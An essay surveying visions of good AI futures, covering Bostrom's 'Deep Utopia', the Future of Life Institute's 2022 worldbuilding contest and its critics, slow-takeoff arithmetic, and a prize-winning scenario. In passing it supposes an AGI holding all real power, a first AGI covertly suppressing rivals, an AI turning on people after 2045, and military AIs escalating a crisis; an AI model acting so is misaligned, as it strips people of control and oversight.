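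Speed is a further difficulty for Karnofsky, because he believes that the long-run future could arrive surprisingly quickly. If advanced AI packed three centuries of change into thirty years, people would face ten times as many steps each year, with less time to try each one and reverse it if it went badly. Living through that might be more like Franklin's sudden arrival than like the gradual history that makes Karnofsky confident.

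His reply still gives more practical guidance than the weirdtopia exercise does. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to prefer changes that volunteers can try first and later undo, and to be wary of any that everyone must adopt at once. A government deciding on a new brain implant could begin with a trial, require that the device be removable, and check after some years how many people had kept it. It would also have to check on the people who refused. If employers had begun to hire only people with implants, many might accept one just to get work, and a high rate of acceptance would no longer show that people liked the change.

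## Deep Utopia: what is left to do when every problem is solved

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a future where machines do everything better than people and human effort has no practical use. Someone deciding whether to accept a brain implant would have no good answer to what it would help them do. He assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, which his previous book, *Superintelligence* (2014), had given readers plenty of reason to doubt. *Deep Utopia* is about whether people who had the unimaginable joy promised in "Letter from Utopia" would also have anything worth doing.

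### A week of lectures

The book is a sort of novel about a lecture course. An older, fictional Bostrom lectures from Monday to Saturday, and students interrupt him with questions. Three friends who have gatecrashed the course discuss it afterwards at the public baths. Handouts cover technical points, and the students also have two fables to read. In one, a fox called Feodor wants to improve life in the forest and makes plans with a pig. In the other, a very rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees, unsure how to benefit something that wants nothing, gradually give it a superintelligent mind. On Saturday a dean stops the last lecture before Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life.

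The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, warns readers not to expect a central thesis. Bostrom agrees that there isn't one. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said he had designed the book "to be an experience". He hopes that if a government, an AI company or humanity as a whole ever has to decide what future it wants, the people involved will read the book first and approach the question in a generous and open-minded spirit.

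Bostrom also calls deep utopia a "philosophical particle accelerator" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*), because extreme conditions can separate values that normally come together. A morning run makes someone fitter, cheers them up and gives them an hour with a friend, so they may not learn which of these they run for until a machine can supply the fitness and the good mood.

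### From plenty to plasticity

Most earlier utopias were shallow, as Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review*. People in them still faced scarcity and sickness, but the government shared resources fairly and everyone had good health care. Bostrom goes beyond this in four steps:

1. In a post-scarcity utopia, everyone has plenty of material goods.
2. In a post-work utopia, machines do all economically valuable work at almost no cost, so nobody needs to hire a human.
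3. In a post-instrumental utopia, people don't need to make an effort for any practical purpose, even to look after themselves.
4. In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape their surroundings, bodies and minds at will.

Smith, who blogs for the *Times of Israel*, illustrates the difference between the second and third steps with Bill Gates, who doesn't have to work but still has to brush his teeth.

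Bostrom also calls a world "solved" when technology and good governance have removed all practical problems. This differs from plasticity, since people without practical problems might still be unable or unwilling to redesign their own minds. A solved world also doesn't satisfy every wish, because if two billionaires each want the world's largest yacht, no amount of economic growth can please both.

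### No jobs, and then no chores

Bostrom calls the loss of all jobs shallow redundancy, and it could happen even if people went on wanting more. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would by now be several times richer and would scarcely need to work. They did become richer, but Bostrom guesses that they work only about 25% less, having spent most of the gains on consumption, much of it to outdo one another. In a post-work world, people who wanted a bigger yacht could not work to pay for it, because AI would do their jobs for less. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, saying in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that people might insist on human priests, prostitutes and politicians.

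Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. He points out that children and retired people have no jobs and nobody regards them as failures, according to another review, McCluskey's *Deep Utopia* (2024). His remedy is a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature, food, conversation and spiritual life. Hammerton finds this part of the book especially persuasive and praises its historical examples.

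One historical example counts against it. Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, worries about AI leading to worlds that are not horrible but "just kind of blah", and quotes an essay by Clara Collier on the Duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV. Saint-Simon lived at Versailles among plays, operas and brilliant company, but spent much of his life in lawsuits over heraldic emblems and over who could wear certain ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. His case shows that free time and great art aren't enough to prevent pettiness, though not that leisure usually causes it, since he was one man at a court that awarded rank as a prize. Bostrom would say that people also need educating for leisure, but a duke at Versailles had access to tutors.

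Deep redundancy also removes people's practical reasons to do things for themselves. Suppose a woman runs three mornings a week. When she loses her job, she has more time to run. Then tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps, so running no longer makes her fitter. Finally, the brain implants that The Independent describes can give her the pleasure and satisfaction of a run without her moving. She can still go running, but her only reason to do so is that she wants to.

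Learning would take longer to become redundant. To give someone a new language directly, a machine would have to read the state of perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they already encode. It would then have to find changes that added the language without damaging memories or personality, and physically make them. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this. Until then, people who want to understand something will have to study it, so studying may outlast most jobs.

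Parenting is Bostrom's hardest case. As Ginevra Davis puts it in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, if an AI nanny were more patient, more stimulating and flawed "in all the right ways", parents who insisted on raising a child themselves would always be doing the child some harm. "Harm" is too strong a word, since by that standard every child alive today is harmed by not having the best parents in the world. But loving parents would still have to wonder whether it was selfish to raise the child themselves.

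Bostrom replied to Bi that an existing relationship between two people has a value of its own. Even if a robot could replace a father without anyone noticing, the child would have lost him, and anyone who cares about truth in relationships should count that as bad. This is convincing for a child who already loves her father, but less so for a newborn, because a nanny who had been there from the first day would be the one with the relationship to protect. Parenting could also fill only a small part of a very long life. Raising one child for twenty years would take up 2% of a thousand-year life.

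Bostrom compares practical needs to the hard outer skeleton that gives an insect its shape. He asks whether people who no longer had to pay the rent or look after their teeth would become "contented pleasure blobs".

### Five defences

Bostrom starts with an empty life and adds one good thing after another. He leaves aside the end of disease, poverty and other evils, although he thinks that might be reason enough to want a solved world.

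Bostrom begins with pleasure, which technology could supply in enormous quantities. He suspects it might be the most important good, and that people who sneer at it would change their minds if they tried it. Perhaps they would, but people who try heroin often want more of it too, and we don't usually treat that as a reason to take it. Pleasure protects people from misery and boredom, but a life with nothing else would lack friendship and understanding.

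The second defence, which Bostrom calls experience texture, gives people something to take pleasure in. They could delight in beauty, scientific truths or the goodness of others, with minds much better able to appreciate them. This restores contact with the world outside their own heads and resembles some traditional ideas of heaven, but people would still only be observing.

When every problem is solved, people can still do things for their own sake. Someone who runs because she enjoys it loses nothing when running stops being useful. This defence works best for people who already have pastimes they love, and offers little to those who enjoyed their work mainly because it got something done.

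Those people might do better with an adopted purpose, a goal that someone chooses in order to have something to strive for. A golfer's goal, for example, is to get the ball into the hole with a club, even though dropping it in by hand would be easier. People in a solved world could likewise make doing without machines part of a goal. They would then face difficulty, need skill and risk failure, but their success would not make the world better off.

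The last defence is meant to make people needed again. Suppose Anna wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna herself to sing at his birthday. Anna can't send a robot, so she has a real reason to do something that she didn't invent for herself. Bostrom admits that such a bare example sounds artificial, but he thinks ordinary life is full of subtler ones. For example, a family that wants to keep up a religious tradition can't have robots perform the rituals. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that a wedding speech written by an AI would disappoint the couple, however good it was.

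Bostrom expects such reasons to matter more once the urgent ones are gone. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but invisible until the sun sets. While there is pain to relieve and injustice to fight, few people think much about honouring their ancestors or whether their lives have a beautiful shape. In a solved world, these "quiet values" could fill a larger part of life, but people would lose the chance to be needed in an emergency, as surgeons are now.

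### Interesting, fulfilled or meaningful

People might have all these things and still lead lives that seem to lack something. Bostrom therefore separates several values that are easy to confuse. One of his examples is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to take intense joy in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Technology could abolish the feeling of boredom, as it has for Peer, but his life is still extremely boring because interestingness is a quality of the life itself.

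Interestingness depends partly on novelty, so it may decline with age. A child's second year doubles her experience, while the 200th year of a life adds only half a percent. Bostrom's fictional self tells his students that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. People could slow the decline by rationing what they learn, and Bostrom told Bi that they might save an unsolved mystery for a special occasion, as they would a rare bottle of champagne. Some pleasures don't depend on novelty. Someone might get everything they can out of Shakespeare in a few decades and still enjoy a cup of tea on their 200th birthday as much as they did a century before.

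Fulfilment, in the usual sense of developing and using one's abilities, is easier to keep. A pianist who has played the same sonatas for a hundred years may have little left to discover in them but still need all her skill to play them. AIs could also design tasks that fully stretched people's enhanced abilities. Peer does badly by this measure, since he could presumably do much more than carve chair legs.

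Meaning is the most difficult of these values to secure. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Hammerton explains that people in deep utopia would fail this test, because machines would produce anything of value without them. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. He proposes that meaning comes from a purpose that is "encompassing" (it takes up much of a person's life) and "transcendental" (it goes beyond their everyday concerns). On this theory, people can have meaningful lives without producing any good themselves.

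He has a point. We think less of someone who admires justice in an unjust country but does nothing, because they could have acted. In a solved world there would be nothing to do, so the admirer would have neglected nothing. But a life can be blameless without being meaningful. A castaway isn't to blame for failing to help famine victims, yet most people would still find more meaning in the life of an aid worker who did. Hammerton concludes that Bostrom has found at least one plausible theory under which utopian lives could be highly meaningful, but has not defended it against its rivals.

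Bostrom's other answer is that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires some way to weigh one value against another, which the book doesn't provide. Suppose an ordinary life today scores 5 out of 10 for pleasure and 5 for meaning, and a life in utopia scores 10 and 2. If the two values count equally, the life in utopia is better, with an average of 6 rather than 5. If an acceptable life must score at least 3 for meaning, the life in utopia is unacceptable however much pleasure it contains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues for minimum levels of this kind because extra entertainment or consumption can't automatically offset severe losses elsewhere. Its examples include coercion, ill health and the destruction of irreplaceable relationships, so someone would still have to show that a lack of meaning is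 a loss of this kind.

### Are the purposes make-believe?

Alexander reads Bostrom's defences as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. People who object only to crude bliss can enjoy art, and those who want drama and danger can climb Everest. He loses patience when he reaches the people who insist on making a difference. In his version of the two friends, one promises to be sad unless the other climbs Everest, and alters their own brain if necessary to ensure this. He calls such solutions "a little gimmicky", though he finds it more natural to play in a sporting contest that a whole community cares about.

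A need can be real even if someone created it on purpose. Parents choose to have a baby who will depend on them, and the baby's hunger is real. But nobody can switch off a baby's hunger by deciding to, whereas in a plastic world Ben could decide at any time to stop caring whether Anna sings, and Anna could stop caring about Ben. Their purposes would last only as long as they chose. This may be enough for a friendship, since friends today could also drift apart if they let themselves, but it is little comfort to someone who wants the world to need them whatever anybody decides.

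Chess has survived decades of stronger computer players, but they have changed it. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he suspected that a human grandmaster had secretly helped it. Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, points out that cheating scandals are now about computers secretly helping humans. Leading players have to study computers' moves, and Burke thinks professional chess has largely become a matter of imitating a machine. Professionals also play for fame and a living, so we can't tell from chess whether people would work as hard at a game that offered neither.

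Alexander doubts that even sport would last. He thinks competitive weightlifting would lose its excitement if a computer could predict from your genes and training, without ever being wrong, exactly how much you could lift after one year or two. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one. These are real problems for anyone who hopes to win, but most people who run a marathon know they won't win, and many could predict their finishing time fairly well. Religion, another of Bostrom's sources of purpose, might suffer too. Alexander suspects that if superintelligent minds could find out which faith, if any, was true, going to church would be no more meaningful than doing one's taxes.

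Alexander's favorite idea in *Deep Utopia* gets only a few passing mentions. Bostrom suggests zones where utopia is suspended, so that climbers who fell into a crevasse could not call a machine to rescue them. Alexander extends this to villages where people would go hungry if the harvest failed, and to simulations in which someone could live as Napoleon with no memory of any other life. The needs inside such a zone would be real, even though people had chosen to enter. But a climber dying in a crevasse might regret the choice and beg for help. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether rescuers could respond, and whether it should be legal to sign away the right to be rescued.

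### Who would live there, and who would govern

Alexander notes that such decisions would give people political questions to argue about, and perhaps a source of meaning, but that Bostrom hardly discusses politics. Bostrom told Greenberg that he had deliberately set aside the problems of aligning AI, governing its use and treating digital minds properly so that he could ask what comes afterwards. He added that people should still spend most of their time on getting there safely. When Wired asked how the benefits would be distributed, he answered that the book assumes everything goes extremely well, and that under good government everyone would have a share, according to index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*.

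That is a fair way to set up a thought experiment, and a book about meaning doesn't have to cover tax. But some of the defences depend on what he left out. Games are no comfort to people who can't afford a decent robot body, and a purpose given by other people could turn into servitude if one side had all the power.

Population growth could undo the solved world. McCluskey complains that Bostrom raises the danger of people multiplying until everyone is poor again, as the economist Thomas Malthus feared, but says too little for readers to judge whether there is a good answer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) uses the same danger to argue in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* that the world would never feel solved. If some beings copy themselves faster than they die, and their descendants inherit the tendency, their numbers will grow exponentially. They will compete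 for resources with one another and with everyone who doesn't want to reproduce.

Expansion into space can't keep up with exponential population growth for long. Suppose a civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed and its population doubles every century. Between its thousandth and ten-thousandth years, the volume of space it occupies would grow by a factor of 1,000, while continued doubling would multiply its population by about a billion billion billion. Well before then, if someone wanted to turn a mountain into candy, thousands of superintelligences would have other plans for it. Schwitzgebel concludes that there would be plenty of difficult and important things to strive for, so nobody would need to worry about being like a bored, spoiled child.

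Schwitzgebel's argument is stronger against the idea of a solved world than against the idea that humans would be redundant. Competition gives people a purpose only if their own efforts help them compete, and a human who wanted to keep land from a superintelligence would do better to let another superintelligence defend it. Ordinary people could then face scarcity and still be redundant. Bostrom could reply that a well-governed world would limit reproduction. Schwitzgebel guesses that such worlds would be unstable, because a single lineage that escaped the limit would restart the competition. Bostrom set aside the question of whether a government could prevent that forever.

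The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, doubts that people like Bostrom's readers would live in such a future or run it. He thinks the book describes what Western academics might want and has little to offer people who care about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Davis adds that the inhabitants would mostly be new kinds of mind, whose interests Bostrom doesn't explore. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, thinks instead that if people survive and remain human, they "won't be all that different". Hanson is probably right about the very distant future, since values have changed a great deal in only a few centuries. But the first people to enter a post-work world may already be alive, and they would face the questions Bostrom raises.

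### What a reader could do with the book

Reviewers disagree about whether the fables help. Alexander found only the vaguest connection between the fox's story and the lectures, and wished that Bostrom had used his talent for fiction to write a story set in deep utopia, though he wasn't sure he could write one himself. An example of an ordinary week there would have made the defences of utopia much easier to judge, although the difficulty of writing one hardly counts against the utopia itself. Some of the fables do bear on the argument. In the story of the space heater, a character asks whether it would have been right to let the heater refuse its new mind, a good question for anyone who wants to enhance other people. Davis mentions that one of the fox's accomplices decides it is his moral duty to father as many young as he can, which raises Malthus's concern about population growth.

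The lack of a conclusion matters more, because Bostrom names pleasure, purpose and meaning as goods but gives no way to compare them. He can say that he wanted to prepare people to deliberate, and that a firm answer might have stopped them thinking, but they would still have to choose between futures that offer different amounts of each.

His leisure culture comes closest to being a target. It excludes a future in which people have money and free time but don't know what to do with them. It also gives a reason to change schools now so that they prepare children for more than employment, a change The Independent describes as an uprooting of the whole curriculum. Governments could test the idea before AGI by offering classes in music, sport or philosophy to recent retirees and checking after a few years whether those who took them were happier than those who didn't.

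Bostrom shows at most that a good life is possible under deep redundancy. His defences make it reasonable to think that people whom nobody needs could still live well, particularly if they have friends who want things from them. That is a reason not to give up on the far future, but it favours hardly any present policy over another, and nobody can yet check whether Anna would still want to sing for Ben after a thousand years. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* makes the much more modest proposal that every large programme to replace workers with machines should keep an account of what happens to the workers' income, health, relationships, skills and sense of meaning. A town whose main employer had just automated its factory could start such an account this year.

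## The 2022 worldbuilding contest: its rules and what they excluded

*Deep Utopia* starts after people have aligned AI and learned to govern it. Two years earlier, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had offered prizes for descriptions of how the world might reach that point. Worldbuilding means inventing a detailed and consistent world, and FLI asked entrants to invent a possible 2045 for our own.

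The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page reports 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. Judges chose 20 finalists, and the public had a month to comment on them before the judges decided the ranking.

The first prize was $20,000. Two runners-up would get $10,000 each, five third-place entries $2,000 each and ten fourth-place entries $1,000 each, and the judges could give up to five extra prizes of $2,000 for anything they especially liked. These add up to $70,000, but FLI advertised a purse of more than $100,000 because it offered larger prizes to larger teams, to encourage people to work together. A team of five received double, so each member would get $8,000 for winning first prize. If every winner had been a team of five, the total would have been $140,000, the maximum that IEEE Spectrum's article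 *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) gives.

### The rules

Every entry had to accept seven ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
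- No major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
- The world isn't a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Yelizarova said 2045 was close enough that most people alive today could imagine being there. Aguirre's examples of a catastrophe were a pandemic that killed half of humanity and a nuclear war between the US and Russia. By that standard, an entrant could have included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began while the contest was open, without clearly breaking the rule.

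The rules excluded a world government and a world of many tiny powers, both of which Aguirre said he could imagine. They also excluded any good future in which countries had decided not to build AGI, or had failed to build it by 2040.

Each entry had four parts. One was a timeline with two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year from 2022 to 2045. Entries also included two short stories, of 750 to 1,000 words each, about a day in someone's life in 2045. Aguirre thought stories like these raise questions that abstract discussion misses. A writer who puts a character in a self-driving car, for example, has to consider who owns the car and whether it spies on its passengers.

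Entrants also had to answer 14 questions, most of them in under 250 words. The Future of Life Institute asked how their world had kept AGI safe, how it had avoided an arms race, and whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest. Other questions covered inequality, human rights, the life expectancy of rich and poor, and how people found fulfilment. The last part of the entry was a non-text work, such as a picture, video or piece of music. Several people who were confident in their writing complained that this requirement would put them off, and one planned to keep prompting an image generator until it produced something decent.

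### Plausible and aspirational

Entries had to be both "plausible" and "aspirational". A plausible world had to be believable, internally consistent and physically possible, but it didn't have to be the most probable one. The Future of Life Institute allowed less probable worlds so that entrants could be as hopeful as possible. An aspirational world had to be somewhere people would like to live. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, used a similar standard for a follow-up scriptwriting contest, which called for a future that most people would want to live in and that was achievable from where we are now. In *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, Yelizarova said, "We're not trying to push utopia," and described the goal as futures that weren't dystopian.

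The two standards are in tension, because the easiest way to make a world more hopeful is to add good luck, which makes it less probable. Adding detail also makes it less probable. A complete timeline contained 48 events. Even if each had a 95% chance of happening once all the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about an 8.5% chance (0.95^48). But detail also makes an invented world feel believable. FLI had worried that vivid disasters lead people to ignore how probable they are, and a vivid success could mislead them in the same way.

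### What the institute hoped to gain

The Future of Life Institute listed four goals for the contest. It wanted people to think about the future more positively and to get ideas for its own policy work and grants. It also hoped to meet collaborators outside its usual circles, especially artists, and to find better ways of talking to the public about AI.

Only the search for policy ideas clearly needed visions that could serve as targets. FLI had some reason to expect that worldbuilding could produce them. In 2019 it had brought together 40 or 50 people to imagine a future, under rules similar to the contest's. Aguirre said on FLI's podcast that the group came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as doctors and lawyers do. The idea led to two published papers, and Aguirre doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it without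 the exercise.

### Could the balance of power survive AGI?

Many comments under FLI's announcement on the EA Forum discussed whether the ground rules contradicted one another. One critic expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and expected it to bring a singularity, a period of technological change so rapid that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it. The critic therefore found it implausible that a world could have AGI for five years and still have three familiar powers in balance. Another commenter worried that stories written under these rules would teach readers false assumptions.

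The harshest critic, writing as Czynski, cited Yudkowsky's "Eutopia is Scary" and argued that the rules forced every future to look normal. Czynski wrote that "a positive vision which is false is a lie". But Yudkowsky's argument is about very good futures, and FLI had asked only for a good 2045. A defender of the contest added that people with a well-aligned AGI might ask it to change the world slowly, so they could enjoy and get used to each improvement.

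One of the people who wrote the rules replied in the Future of Life Institute's comment thread that the aim was a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". The rule writers had kept most of the world as it was, in a spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and did not claim that this was the most likely future. They meant the contest as a first step, and later exercises could try more radical assumptions.

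AGI would itself affect wealth, armies and alliances, so entrants couldn't keep these the same without explaining why AGI hadn't changed them. FLI wanted that explanation. On 21 January it added a note that the rules were meant to focus entrants on how the world might avoid wars and upsets of power as AGI arrives. Aguirre admitted on the podcast that there was "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a familiar world, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. The contest was therefore less like an experiment with one variable than an exercise in explaining how a known outcome came about.

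Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, suggested one solution. The AGI might hold all the real power but release new technology slowly because people had asked it to. It might also leave many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people wanted those governments to still matter. The contest's defender thought this was the kind of work FLI was looking for. The scenario fits the wording of the rules, but few readers would expect "balance of power" to describe three governments that can make only the decisions the AGI allows.

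Czynski objected to such restraint because someone else would soon build a second AGI and use it less modestly. Another commenter replied that the first AGI could quietly stop rivals from appearing. If it did, one AI would dominate the world, and the entrant would have to explain why China accepted an AI that answered to Americans, or the reverse.

### The arithmetic of a slow takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and over eight years before it first doubles within two.

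Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the eight-year and two-year doublings to show that the contest's timing was possible:

1. If output doubles in eight years, it grows by an average of 2^(1/8) − 1, or about 9% a year. Shah described this as roughly double the current rate.
2. Suppose growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years. Four years of the doubling are then left.
3. The two-year doubling starts after that, and takes two more years.
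4. Output would still have to double in half a year before the singularity, so the singularity is more than six years away when growth reaches 9%.

If "AGI" means the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, it can exist for five years without a singularity. Shah's figure is also a minimum, because it is based on a jump straight from an eight-year doubling to a two-year one. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the eight-year doubling would be followed by doublings of 4, 2, 1 and ½ years and so on, which add up to 8 years. With the four years left in the eight-year doubling, the gap would be about 12 years.

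Shah's arithmetic answers the objection about timing but not the one about power. In his six-year version, output would grow by about 9% a year for four years and then by about 41% a year, so the world economy would double within five years of AGI (1.09^4 × 1.41 ≈ 2). If one of the three powers entered the fast phase a year before the others, its economy would grow by about 30% relative to theirs in that year. Czynski similarly replied that even a slow takeoff would cause "moderate-to-major disruptions in geopolitics". The balance might survive if all three powers grew at about the same rate, but an entrant would have to explain why they did.

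Shah's answer also depends on a fairly broad definition of AGI. An AGI that met Yelizarova's stricter definition could do AI research as well as people can, and its owners could run many copies. It is hard to see why an economy with millions of these workers would grow by only 9% a year, unless governments or a shortage of chips or robots held it back.

In the six-year version, a world that reached AGI in 2040 would also be only about a year from the singularity in 2045. The contest's defender noticed that a world where nobody had solved alignment could pass the same test. Its timeline would show a series of good inventions until 2045, and the AI would turn on people in 2050. The defender expected judges to mark down such an entry for not being aspirational, but an entrant could easily write one by accident by not thinking past the final year.

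The rules' co-author pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, then gave about a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than five years after AGI. Christiano leaned toward expecting gradual change but still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. These estimates measure different things, but both suggest that the contest's timing was reasonable to explore in 2022 but risky to rely on.

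### Playing on easy mode

Kokotajlo's main objection would apply even if the rules were consistent. He asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. Writers would have made the virus less infectious and less deadly than it was, and masks and vaccines more effective. A government that based its plans on these stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to damage the economy but too mild to control the virus.

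Kokotajlo thought entrants would treat AI in the same way. People mostly can't control how quickly AI takes off or how hard alignment is, but a writer who needs a happy ending can choose whatever speed and difficulty help. He called this playing on "easy mode" and suggested telling entrants to start from realistic conditions and reach a good outcome through people's actions, however difficult. The rules' co-author agreed that success through good decisions was more interesting than success through luck, and said FLI would consider changing the rules to emphasise this.

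The defender replied that an unlikely story can still be a good way to describe a goal, because every very ambitious start-up once had a business plan that read like science fiction. One such plan was to build a private rocket, then a reusable one, then a satellite network to pay for a settlement on Mars. This is a good argument for plans that require difficult actions, but Kokotajlo objected to plans that assume convenient facts about the world, as a rocket company would if it planned on weaker gravity.

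A finalist who returned to the Future of Life Institute's comment thread after the contest admitted that their entry made it seem inevitable that governments would adopt better ways of making decisions, when this was really "a bit of a longshot". The finalist was also surprised by how gloomy many other entries were about the climate and giant corporations. Few were gloomy about alignment, the finalist said, because many entrants didn't seem to realise it was difficult. If that is right, Kokotajlo correctly predicted where entries would assume good luck, though some entrants assumed it out of ignorance and not because they wanted a happy ending.

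### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The contest's assumption that AGI would exist by 2040 looks more plausible now than it did in 2022. In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, and forecasters gave it a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036.

But an earlier AGI makes the other rules harder to meet. If AGI arrives in late 2030, the world of 2045 will have had it for about 14 years instead of five. Shah's minimum of six years would put the singularity as early as 2036, and the steadier version of his arithmetic in about 2042. An entrant who accepted the 2030 date would need a takeoff even slower than an ordinary slow takeoff, perhaps because governments had agreed to hold AI back.

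AI has also begun to speed up its own development. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI assistance makes coding about twice as fast, and that the gain over unassisted work doubles every five months. If that continued, coding would be three times as fast after five months and five times as fast after ten. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that her January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious by early March.

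World output, meanwhile, is growing at far below 9% a year. This is awkward for Shah's defence of the rules, which relied on the economy speeding up for years before AI became overwhelming. If AI's abilities keep outpacing its effect on the economy, superintelligence could arrive before output has doubled in eight years. This remains uncertain. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was a gap of about 22 months between a weak form of AGI and a superintelligent system that answers questions, with a one-in-four chance that the gap would be more than 13 years.

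### What an assumed ending can teach

The contest could not show how likely a good outcome is. All 144 teams had to imagine worlds that avoided a major war, so their entries are no evidence that our world will avoid one. Even if most teams had used the same kind of treaty to do this, it would show only what they believed in, or what they thought the judges would like. The contest's defender suggested that FLI hold a companion contest on how everything could go wrong. That would have helped, because a treaty that appeared as often in the failures as in the successes would be unlikely to explain the difference between them.

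Working backwards from a good ending can still produce ideas, as it did in 2019 with the AI assistants. It also forces people who hope for a peaceful transition to say what they think would keep the peace, so others can look for weak steps in their reasoning. The yearly figures also help readers check a timeline. One that has AI raising GDP by 25% in 2026 has already gone wrong, so its later years deserve less trust.

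Kokotajlo's example suggests a way to sort the ideas. In January 2020, paying for spare vaccine factories would have been cheap insurance however severe the virus turned out to be, whereas a light lockdown would have worked only against a mild one. Someone reading a contest entry could suppose that AGI arrives in 2028 instead, with superintelligence within six months, and ask which of its proposals would still help. A treaty that took ten years to negotiate would come too late. A law making AI assistants loyal to their users could be in force by then, but it would do little against an AI that had stopped obeying anyone.

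## Four prize-winning worlds and how they reach 2045

The Future of Life Institute gave first prize to "To Light", by Mako Yass. "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, shared second place with "Core Central", by seven researchers at Cambridge. "Hall of Mirrors", by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, won a third prize. The contest rules required AGI by 2040 and no major war, so each entry had to explain why countries didn't fight over AI or lose control of it. In *Imagine A World* (2023), the institute's podcast series about eight winning entries, the creators explained how their worlds were supposed to work, and some acknowledged how unlikely those worlds were.

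### "Peace Through Prophecy"

Most governments handled COVID badly, and Wagner doubted that they would manage advanced AI any better. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, notes that writers on LessWrong usually hope to get around this problem by building an aligned superintelligence first and using it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. He wanted a second plan, in which governments improve before AI becomes that powerful. His story has six steps:

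1. In 2024 China encourages its local governments to automate their administration with AI. Most provinces make modest changes. A few let AI models adjust certain tax rates, or combine AI with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.
2. These experiments work, and other provinces and countries copy them to keep up with their rivals' economic growth. Each reform makes the next one easier to pass.
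3. In the 2030s governments start to nationalise the leading AI laboratories and rush AI into their armed forces, but still pay too little attention to alignment.
4. In 2038 American and Chinese military AIs respond to each other's manoeuvres around the South China Sea by recommending more and more aggressive deployments. For about a day, each country believes the other is invading. High-level talks end this "Flash Crash War".
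5. In 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge the top AI projects into one international programme to solve alignment, and they control the supply of chips to stop anyone else from building advanced AI.
6. By 2045 companies and individuals can use AI of nearly human ability. A few slightly superhuman systems, under strict limits, work on medicine and AI safety, and the most advanced designs stay in secure laboratories.

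The people involved would have good reason to take some of these steps, but other steps depend on luck.

Competition between governments can make them wiser, because if one province grows faster after a reform, officials elsewhere have a reason to copy it. But competition also rewards growth and military strength, and in Wagner's story the same rivalry drives the rush to arm with AI. Competition therefore doesn't ensure that governments become wiser faster than their weapons become dangerous.

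The process starts mostly by luck. Wagner writes that the Chinese experiments go "better than expected" and set off the race for better government by accident. They also lead Beijing to give up much of its power, until provincial governors make up most of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Faster growth might explain why China's leaders would copy a tax policy, but not why they would let other people replace them.

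Prediction markets have a larger role in the United States, where Congress no longer passes laws directly. It chooses a weighted index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and traders bet on how each proposed law would affect it. If they expect the index to reach 103 with a bill and 101 without it, the bill automatically becomes law, as long as it is easy to understand and respects people's rights. This system, called futarchy, gives traders a concrete incentive to correct bad forecasts, because anyone who knows better than the market can make money by correcting the price.

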